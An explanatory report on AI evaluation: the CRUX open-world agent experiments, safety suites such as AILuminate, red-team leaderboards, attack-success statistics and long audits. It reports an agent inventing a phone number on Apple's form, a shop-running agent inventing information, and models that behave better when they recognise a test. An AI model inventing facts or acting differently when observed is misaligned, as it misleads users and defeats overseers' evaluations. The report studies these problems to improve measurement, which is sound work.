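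On GDPval, by contrast, win rates declined on longer tasks. METR's time horizon, which describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, also relies on longer tasks being harder, and the Center for AI Safety concludes that this measure does not suit the index. The evidence for a flat relationship between project length and success is fairly weak. Freelancers reported their own hours, and 16% of the projects have no time recorded. If the rest fell into four equal groups by length, Fable 5's success rate in each would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate decline. Longer projects may also differ in kind from shorter ones. Comparing long and short projects of the same kind, such as two animations, would be a fairer test of whether length itself makes work harder for AI, but 240 projects across 23 categories are too few for that.

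## CRUX and evaluation by a single long real-world task

The Remote Labor Index covers 240 projects and records little more about each than whether a client would accept the result. Some researchers instead give an AI agent one long real-world task, help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and study everything it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They also introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project led from Princeton University that aims to run a new evaluation every month or two.

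The CRUX researchers argue that benchmark scores can either overstate or understate what an AI can do. A task specified precisely enough to mark automatically can also be trained for, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. But an agent that could do a job may fail a benchmark because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. A person can easily step in to solve the CAPTCHA when there is only one task, but nobody can do that across hundreds.

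A benchmark estimates average performance, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can achieve with a generous budget and some help. They reason that what is possible today at great expense may soon be cheap and common, and that institutions need time to prepare.

### What counts as open-world

Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to tell open-world evaluations from benchmarks:

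| Dimension | Open-world evaluation | Typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Live users, services or platforms | A closed test environment |
| Complexity and duration | Days or weeks of human effort | Minutes or hours |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | A large suite |
| Human intervention | Allowed for incidental obstacles | Only to set up the test |
| Method of evaluation | Close reading of the agent's logs | One overall score |

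Logs record what the agent did and, where available, its written reasoning. No single dimension is decisive, so an experiment in a closed environment can still qualify if it consists of one long task that people judge by studying the agent's behaviour.

The researchers place these evaluations at the end of a five-level scale. Their essay version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, gives examples of each level.

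| Level | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | MMLU, GPQA | People rarely ask AI multiple-choice questions |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | Short interactions |
| Agent benchmarks scored by outcome | SWE-bench, WebArena | No record of how the agent succeeded or failed |
| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's time horizon | Predefined tasks in closed environments |
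| Open-world evaluations | CRUX | Hard to repeat or standardise |

Kapoor and colleagues classify the same tasks differently depending on who grades them. They consider GDPval, graded by professionals, similar to an open-world evaluation, but place GDPval-AA, which uses model judges, closer to benchmarks scored by outcome.

### An agent publishes an iPhone app

In the first CRUX experiment, an agent had to build a simple app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test coding, so the researchers were more interested in the administrative work of publishing. The agent had to sign the app digitally, put a privacy policy online, prepare screenshots, complete Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers. The researchers would count the experiment as a success if the app was published, and would also record how often the agent needed help.

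The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that supports long tasks. The agent controlled a virtual Mac and had its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The researchers told it that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely ask for help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They checked its progress once a day.

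Two dry runs beforehand exposed faults in the set-up. Neither submitted anything, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Setting everything up took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees.

According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agent needed only 45 minutes in the real run to build a breathing-exercise app called Breathe Easy, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

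People intervened five times:

| Intervention | Reason | Counted against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving security prompts | Apple blocks simulated clicks on them | No |
| Logging in to the developer account | Apple's requirements | No |
| Restarting OpenClaw | It had crashed | No |
| Approving the app's release | Apple's policy | No |
| Pointing the agent to login details it already had | It could not find them | Yes |

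Kapoor and colleagues describe the last failure as a memory problem rather than a lack of ability, because the agent then found a stored access key and carried on. That seems generous, since keeping track of things is a large part of any ten-day job. They acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was also a judgement call, and someone using the same agent at work would have had to restart it too. The headline figure of one avoidable intervention could reasonably be two, but the researchers describe all five interventions, so readers can count for themselves.

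The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. The researchers had set the agent to check every 5 minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, without being asked, the agent gave the checks to subagents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

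The $25 figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to flood the App Store with apps, because the set-up is needed only once and checking every few minutes is unnecessary. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result.

### What a pass mark would have hidden

Apple approved the app, so a benchmark scored by outcome would have recorded one success in one attempt. But a later review of the logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which nobody had noticed at the time. The agent had asked for help with the missing login details, so it is hard to predict when it would ask and when it would make something up. The warning about unnecessary requests may have encouraged it to invent the number.

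Apple also approved an app with a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors, so approval is evidently a low bar for quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the experiment did not test whether the agent could respond to a rejection, which is one of the harder parts of publishing an app.

A pass/fail score could also have understated the agent's ability. If the rules had banned all human help, the agent would have failed at Apple's security prompts, because Apple designed them so that software could not approve them.

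### A compiler and a shop

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed ten earlier open-world evaluations, which cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars. Often only the experimenters had written about the results. Almost every report lacked a clear statement of what the test measured, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of costs alongside results.

In one of them, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of existing tests and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from the standard compiler GCC, even when GCC's optimisations were switched off. Once the compiler reached about 100,000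 lines of code, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler that no professional would use. One user reported that it could not compile "hello world", traditionally the first program a beginner writes. Kapoor and colleagues think the two sides disagreed so sharply because nobody had specified what the project was measuring. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use.

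In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, managing its stock, prices and dealings with customers. The first phase lost money because of poor planning, invented information and excessive discounts. The second phase made a profit each week, although Wall Street Journal journalists still persuaded the agent to give its stock away. The second phase used more locations as well as newer models, so the improvement can't be credited to better models alone.

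The compiler is much easier for outsiders to check than the shop. Its code is public, so anyone can run it and report faults. The shop's profits depended on who came in and what they asked for, and nobody can repeat those conversations with a different model. Anthropic also did not disclose what Project Vend cost to run.

### What one run can support

The App Store experiment shows that an agent can get an app published with a little help, but a single run gives very little information about how often an agent would succeed. The exact 95% confidence interval for one success in one run is 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is 2.5% because an agent with that success rate would succeed in a single attempt 2.5% of the time, the usual cut-off for the lower end of the interval.

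Unbroken success in further runs would raise the lower limit quickly at first:

| Result | 95% interval for the success rate | Cost at $1,000 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% | $1,000 |
| 3 in 3 | 29% to 100% | $3,000 |
| 10 in 10 | 69% to 100% | $10,000 |
| 30 in 30 | 88% to 100% | $30,000 |

Repeating only the cheap part of the task would also have been useful. Ten more attempts at building the app and filling in the forms, without submitting them, would have cost less than $250 and shown how often the agent invents a phone number.

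These intervals apply only to repeated attempts at the same task. As with the school science tasks, success on one task does little to predict success on another. For example, a banking app would raise problems that a breathing app does not.

A single success is even weaker evidence if evaluators don't report failed attempts. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget or number of attempts, where evaluators can afford to measure it.

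They also say that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because results may vary more between runs of one model than between models. Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time and agent B 50%. If each gets one run, A will look better 40% of the time, B will look better 10% of the time, and they will tie the other 50%. The ranking would also depend on the help each agent received, and on whether the agent tested second could read about the first one's attempt online.

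Results still vary widely between runs in recent tests. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday office and personal tasks, gives agents each task three times under identical conditions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one scaffold and lost to it in another, so even a reliable ranking might apply only to one scaffold.

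*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) is an example of a middle course. It gave models 36 long AI research and engineering tasks, each with a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and ran every model three times on every task, for a total of 756 runs. It reports the average and the best of the three scores, which can rank models differently. A model that scores 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 has a higher best score but a lower average than one that scores 0.6 every time.

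### Whether standardisation is part of the problem

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that different groups may get results that cannot be compared, but they consider this acceptable because standardisation is itself part of what limits benchmarks. To give every system the same test, a developer has to fix the task in advance, exclude the live internet and unpredictable people, and choose a result that a computer can check. This removes much of what makes real work difficult. Repairing a faulty benchmark is also awkward, because scores from before and after the repair are not comparable.

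One objection to CRUX is that results nobody can repeat are hard to correct. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, and METR could have maintainers review patches that had passed, because the items were fixed and public. If the App Store agent succeeded partly by luck, nobody can tell from its logs how much luck contributed. Kapoor and colleagues themselves cite the statistician David Donoho, who credits shared benchmarks with much of the field's progress over 50 years.

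Their argument is convincing for the choice of task, but much less so for the rest of the evaluation's design, because evaluators can leave a task open-ended and still agree in advance on the budget, the permitted help, the number of runs and the judges. The reporting rules that Kapoor and colleagues propose are a step towards this. Evaluators should state what ability they are testing and what a success would imply, and record when, why and how people intervened. They should do dry runs, report costs, and analyse and publish the logs. They should also use software to monitor the run for problems, which might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it.

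Published logs let outsiders check whether the evaluators described a run correctly, even though nobody can repeat it exactly. But a log can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process), too many for anyone to read in full. Evaluators often use AI to search the logs, but Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that these tools make mistakes and need evaluating too.

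Two log readers working separately can provide an estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose one finds ten problems, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second reader found four of the first reader's ten, or 40%. If the second reader's eight problems are also 40% of all problems, there are about 20 in total. Together the readers found 14, so they missed about six. The true number missed is probably higher, because both readers will tend to notice the same obvious problems.

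### The second experiment: unpublished research questions

The second CRUX experiment tested whether agents can do open-ended AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its internal weights. The other was about detecting when changes in the data have made a model that predicts from tables less accurate. Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

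These graders knew the questions extremely well, and the agent could not find the answers online. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Sending the papers to a conference would avoid both biases, but conference reviewers are not very consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33.

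The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in rented computers, but its research judgement was poor. It planned 42 hours of exploration for the personality question but settled on a method after five. For the other question, it tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. It spent less than half of its model budget on each paper, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

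The researchers again helped the agent by fixing a bug in OpenClaw, extending the deadline by 24 hours and asking for a more readable rewrite. The extension and the rewrite request were more generous than restarting a crashed program, because they gave the agent a chance to improve its work. If the papers had been accepted, it would have been hard to say how much credit the agent deserved. They were rejected even with this help, which makes the failure more convincing. The bug could weaken that conclusion, because it wiped part of the agent's working memory 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it mattered much, since the two papers failed in similar ways.

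With no successes in two runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0% to 84%, so the scores alone cannot show that such agents nearly always fail. The logs are better evidence because the same mistakes appeared in both runs. Many also appeared when the researchers gave the second question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, Codex. That agent managed its budget badly in a different way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

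Reading logs, however, leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The researchers disagreed about whether the failures came from a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early idea. Several of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate. They disclose this, and their summary of the experiment, Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, says they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team.

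They also asked twelve collaborators for predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the results were obvious. The median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix, but it did not.

The finding applies to the models of mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, and the team could not test Anthropic's best model at the time because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers. Each repeat will need new unpublished papers, because the agents could find the old ones online. A higher score could therefore mean that the models have improved or that the questions were easier. Running an older model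 on the new questions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

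## Safety testing by fixed suites, red teams and open-ended audits

Safety testers look for misbehaviour that may occur once in thousands of conversations or only when a user tries to provoke it. They can send every model a fixed suite of prompts and score the replies automatically. They can also use a red team, meaning people or software that search for ways to make a model misbehave. Developers also run long audits to study how a model behaves over whole conversations or tasks. They report the results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models.

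### AILuminate

AILuminate is a fixed suite from MLCommons, a non-profit association of AI companies and researchers. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, breaches of privacy and advice on subjects such as health and law. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. Each item is one prompt and one reply, so the suite can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation.

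A panel of model judges decides whether each reply breaks the suite's written rules. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) keep the judges' identities secret so that no developer can use the panel as a filter and earn a perfect score for a model that isn't perfectly safe. A model's score is the percentage of its replies that break the rules. Its grade depends mostly on how that percentage compares with a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights.

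| Grade | Replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate |

A model's grade can therefore change even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that breaks the rules in 0.9% of replies is graded Very Good if the reference breaks them in 2%, but only Good if better small models later bring the reference down to 1%.

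Ghosh and colleagues think the judges' mistakes are the largest source of error. They tuned the panel to miss as few violations as possible, which makes it flag many harmless replies. They argue that these false alarms affect the grades much less than the scores, because the reference is subject to them too. But false alarms also make models look more alike. If the panel caught every violation and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies, a reference with a true violation rate of 1% would score 4.0%, and a model with a true rate of 4% would score 6.9%. The model should be graded Poor because its true rate is four times the reference's, but the measured ratio of 1.7 would make it Fair.

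The top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold, so the comparison with the reference doesn't offset the panel's errors. On 12,000 prompts, an Excellent model can have at most 12 violations. A panel that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 500 would record about 24 violations for a perfect model. This may partly explain why no system has earned the top grade in the results on MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

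That benchmark is a draft version of AILuminate that tests models under jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored worse under attack than on ordinary prompts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), most were rated Good or Very Good under normal conditions, and some fell by a full grade or more under attack. MLCommons withheld the models' names, so buyers can't use these results to choose between products.

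Even a suite of attacks is fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the model. Ghosh and colleagues describe preliminary work by the company PRISM Eval, whose software adjusted its prompts based on the model's responses. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

### Red teams

Red teams adapt in this way, but their findings are harder to turn into a score. In 2026 the mobile industry association GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi invited people to find failures in eight African languages. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026), 320 participants made more than 42,000 attempts, from which the organisers produced 4,216 validated tests. Participants chose what to try and how often, so the ratio of validated tests to attempts, about one in ten, is not the models' failure rate.

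The organisers published the tests as a fixed suite, without results for individual models. Anyone can repeat the tests, which is valuable because safeguards that work in English often fail in languages with less training data. But a suite made from a red team's successful attacks can be unfair to the model they targeted, because it contains that model's known weaknesses and may miss those that only other models have.

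FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable attack on each of four models. It defines a reusable attack as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. To make the estimates, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, used software to run several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions, and assumed that the attacker had the same software.

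| Model | Estimated cost of finding a reusable attack |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that works in every domain, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The gap between the two stronger models and the two weaker ones is far too large to come from small choices in the method. But the test can't rank the top two, because it broke neither. Its definition of success also excludes some dangerous results, such as an attack that works on 70% of requests.

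The dollar figures apply only to an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's software. With expert guidance, the number of reusable attacks rose about tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also left some known attacks out of the test and says that surviving it does not certify a model as secure.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Most red-team studies report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful goals, such as getting help with a phishing website, that the attacker achieved. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing these rates often fails to show which model is safer or which attack is more effective, because studies differ in how many attempts they allow, which goals they include and what they count as a success.

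If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a published study, which reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of goals against a version of Meta's Llama 2 and an older attack on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack had 392 replies per goal from which to select the most promising, while the older one had only one.

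They also tested repetition by itself, sending each of another study's harmful requests 50 times, unaltered, to a smaller Llama 2 model. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The other study's best attack had achieved 88%, although a different judge scored it.

Two models with the same average success rate for a single attempt can differ greatly under repeated attempts. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of giving in to each of 100 harmful requests, while model B always gives in to one of them and never to the rest. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is about 63% for A and still 1% for B. Evaluators therefore need to report results for several numbers of attempts, and to choose the number that the attacker they are worried about is likely to make.

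The goals can be just as misleading. In the study that supplied the requests, some models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 "harmful" requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of these were innocuous, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. A high success rate on such requests may only show that a model answers ordinary questions.

As with HealthBench, a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make their scores differ when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which attacks succeed half the time against both models, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, which implies that it counts 16% of failed attacks on the first model as successes and 30% on the second.

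False alarms matter more when real failures are rare. If attacks truly succeeded 1% of the time against both models, the same judge would give success rates of about 17% for the first and 31% for the second. Almost all of the recorded successes, and almost all of the difference between the models, would come from refusals and other harmless replies that the judge misread.

### Who decides what is harmful

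People often disagree about which replies are harmful. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten prompts about political activities with OpenAI's usage rules, they judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Clearer rules would settle some such cases, but people sincerely disagree about others.

When groups disagree about what is harmful, a score can depend on whom the evaluator hires. Suppose 30% of people in one country and 80% in another consider a certain reply harmful. A majority of three graders would call it harmful 22% of the time if all three came from the first country, and 90% if all came from the second. If each grader were equally likely to come from either country, the figure would be 57%. Adding graders from only one country would make the verdict more consistent but no more representative.

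AILuminate's developers trained their judges on replies labelled by a majority vote of three people, far fewer than the 40 to 100 graders per conversation that one analysis of the DICES safety ratings favoured. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their rules to fit American cultural norms and did not ask for public comments.

For some hazards, expertise matters more than representation. MLCommons asked a group at Stanford's psychiatry department to examine replies about suicide and self-harm, because specialists may recognise unacceptable answers that ordinary graders miss. Averaging a psychiatrist's verdict with those of two untrained graders could hide a problem that only the psychiatrist noticed. But for offensive jokes, there may be no expert whose opinion should outweigh that of the people the jokes are about.

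DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre, is a suite of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the roughly 30 models Scale tested differed significantly from experts in how severe they rated the questions, and usually answered those they had recognised as potentially dangerous. An evaluator who used one of these models as a judge would first need to check its severity ratings against those of chemists.

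### Long audits and ImpactBench

Testing single replies can give a poor idea of how a model behaves in conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared attack success rates in single exchanges and in longer conversations. The rates differed by 55 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. The extra chances that longer conversations give an attacker can't explain why the difference changes direction. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it benefits from showing that standard tests miss risks.

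In a long audit, investigators place a model in an invented situation, continue for many turns and then study what it did. A person or another model can play the user. An audit can uncover behaviour that nobody thought to test for, such as the invented phone number found in the CRUX logs. But its results depend on which situations the investigators invent and what they notice in the records.

Developers have had to rely more on open-ended methods as models have reached top scores on fixed tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". They say this forces evaluators to use noisier, real-world methods to assess what such models can do. Saturation on tests of dangerous abilities also removes a simple argument for safety. A low score on a hacking test is evidence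 that a model can't do much damage, but once a model passes all the tests, the developer has to show that the model won't misuse the ability or that safeguards will stop people who try to.

Readers often can't check the figures in developers' safety documents. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine such documents and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

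Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023, reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts, a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and Kaur points out that the card does not give the number of harmful replies. If one harmful reply was enough for a prompt to count, there were between four and 20, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all replies. The rate per reply is more useful for estimating how often users will see a harmful one.

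ImpactBench, a public benchmark released in October 2026, applies the long-audit method on a large scale. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) turns 26 existing benchmarks into 809 measures of how a model treats the person using it. A good tutor, for example, should guide a student's reasoning rather than just do the homework. For each measure, a model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model being tested. A model judge then decides whether a beneficial behaviour was present or a harmful one was absent.

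The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for beneficial behaviour, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out particular behaviours and gave the simulated users adversarial goals, so the results don't show that nearly half of ordinary conversations are harmful. The benchmark also measures only how models behave, not whether real students learn less.

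The judge agreed with the majority of the human experts in 83.3% of the conversations they reviewed, and kappa was 0.667. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the chance agreement:

(0.833 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) = 0.50

Chance agreement is as low as 50% only when at least one side's verdicts are evenly split, so a judge could not have done well here by passing nearly everything. The agreement is good for open-ended grading. But a majority verdict is steadier than one expert's opinion, so the figure does not measure how often individual experts would agree with the judge or with each other.

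The same accuracy would be much less useful in a test where failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 2% of conversations and the judge is right 83.3% of the time about both good and bad ones. The judge would flag 18% of conversations as failures, and only about one in 11 of those would contain a real failure.

ImpactBench's overall results are also much more informative than its results on any single measure. The totals work out at six conversations per measure for each model. If a model passed all six, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for that measure would still be 39%.

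### What zero failures prove

That figure comes from a general rule for tests in which nothing goes wrong. If a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate that would reduce this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model never fails on them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The model could still give more than 5,000 harmful replies to a million similar requests.

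Ruling out rarer failures takes many more tests, as Kaur calculates:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Kaur rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time, so it is strong evidence about common failures. For failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, so a clean result does almost nothing to distinguish them. Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

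The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but many suites contain variations on the same few prompts. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The upper bound would then be roughly 1.1%.

The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By one measure of similarity, the suites' prompts scored 0.18 with each other and only 0.057 with the real messages. Clean results on these suites are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. The prompts may still resemble those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to confirm this.

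A red-team expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each one in light of the last, has completed one search, so the formula can't simply use 100 as n. Kaur argues that the search's value depends on how well it distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. If it finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If it instead finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing is only 1.5 times as likely.

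To measure the 90%, evaluators must run the same search on a model they already know to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against these models. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a red team found nothing because the model is secure or because the team is ineffective.

### Safety scores that measure capability

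A score can be precise and still measure something other than safety. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues summarised each model's results on many capability tests in a single number, then checked how closely its scores on safety benchmarks followed that number. The relationship was strong for many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a more capable model, without doing any work on safety.

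Such a benchmark still has some use, because some harms come from incompetence. A model that understands medicine better will give fewer dangerous answers by mistake. But its score is then weak evidence of whether it would refuse to help a poisoner. Comparing models of similar general ability would help separate the effect of safety work from that of capability.

Cisco cites later reviews which found that scores on many safety benchmarks tracked models' capability more closely than their safety. Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored near the top of HELM Safety, a collection of five safety benchmarks, with scores between 0.90 and 0.98. Such a narrow range makes it hard to show that one leading model is safer than another.

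Lack of ability can also make a model look safe. When Ghosh and colleagues tried out tests that combined pictures with text, some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable version might understand the request and comply. A model that refuses everything would earn a perfect AILuminate score but be useless, so evaluators also need to report how often a model refuses harmless requests. XSTest, one of the benchmarks in HELM Safety, includes 250 safe prompts for this purpose.

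### Models that recognise a test

Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, have found that models can recognise when they are being tested and may change their behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues told their App Store agent that it was in an evaluation, partly because hiding this from capable models is becoming impractical. They argue that recognising the test matters less when measuring capability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. In a safety test, good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the model recognised the test.

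Suppose a model recognises 90% of 520 harmful prompts as tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes all 520, only the other 52 prompts show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to 5.6%. Adding thousands of prompts that look equally artificial would barely help.

Kaur notes that this also weakens the check of a red team using a deliberately unsafe model. If that model misbehaves openly while the model under test behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the red team will seem more effective than it is.

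Evaluators can look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test, and compare its behaviour with and without those signs. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The most artificial situations may also be the most extreme, so a difference in behaviour could come from the situation rather than from recognition. Tests built from real requests should be harder to recognise, although they also make it harder to give every model the same test.

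### When several institutes test one model

National AI safety institutes could show how much a result depends on the evaluator. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in which members of an international network of institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B together. They reported that seemingly small differences in method, and in how each team ran the model, could affect the results. The pilot covered general knowledge, invented facts and performance in different languages. Results would probably vary more in tests of resistance to attack, because evaluators would also have to agree on the goals, the number of attempts and what counts as harm.

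Institutes could find the source of a disagreement by exchanging their records. Suppose institute A reports that a model fails in 4% of conversations and institute B reports 9%. Each then uses its own judge to score the other's conversations:

| | Institute A's judge | Institute B's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Institute A's conversations | 4% | 8% |
| Institute B's conversations | 5% | 9% |

Here the choice of judge accounts for four of the five points, and differences in how the institutes ran the test account for the remaining point. The institutes should therefore start by comparing the conversations on which their judges disagree. This requires only the stored conversations, so they could do it even after the developer had withdrawn the model.

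## The Artificial Analysis index and the search for a common scale

Institutes that disagree about a model can rescore the same conversations. Scores from different tests are harder to compare, because 60% on a coding suite and an Elo rating of 1500 for office work use different units. Artificial Analysis, the company behind GDPval-AA, still combines such scores into one number, the Intelligence Index, which people often quote as a general measure of how good a model is.

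### Nine tests in one number

The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%. Artificial Analysis gives these weights for version 5.0.1, from November 2026:

| Category | Test | Scoring | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (91 office tasks) | Model judges, with rubrics and pairwise comparisons | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (657 tasks in simulated business apps) | A program checks the result | 5% |
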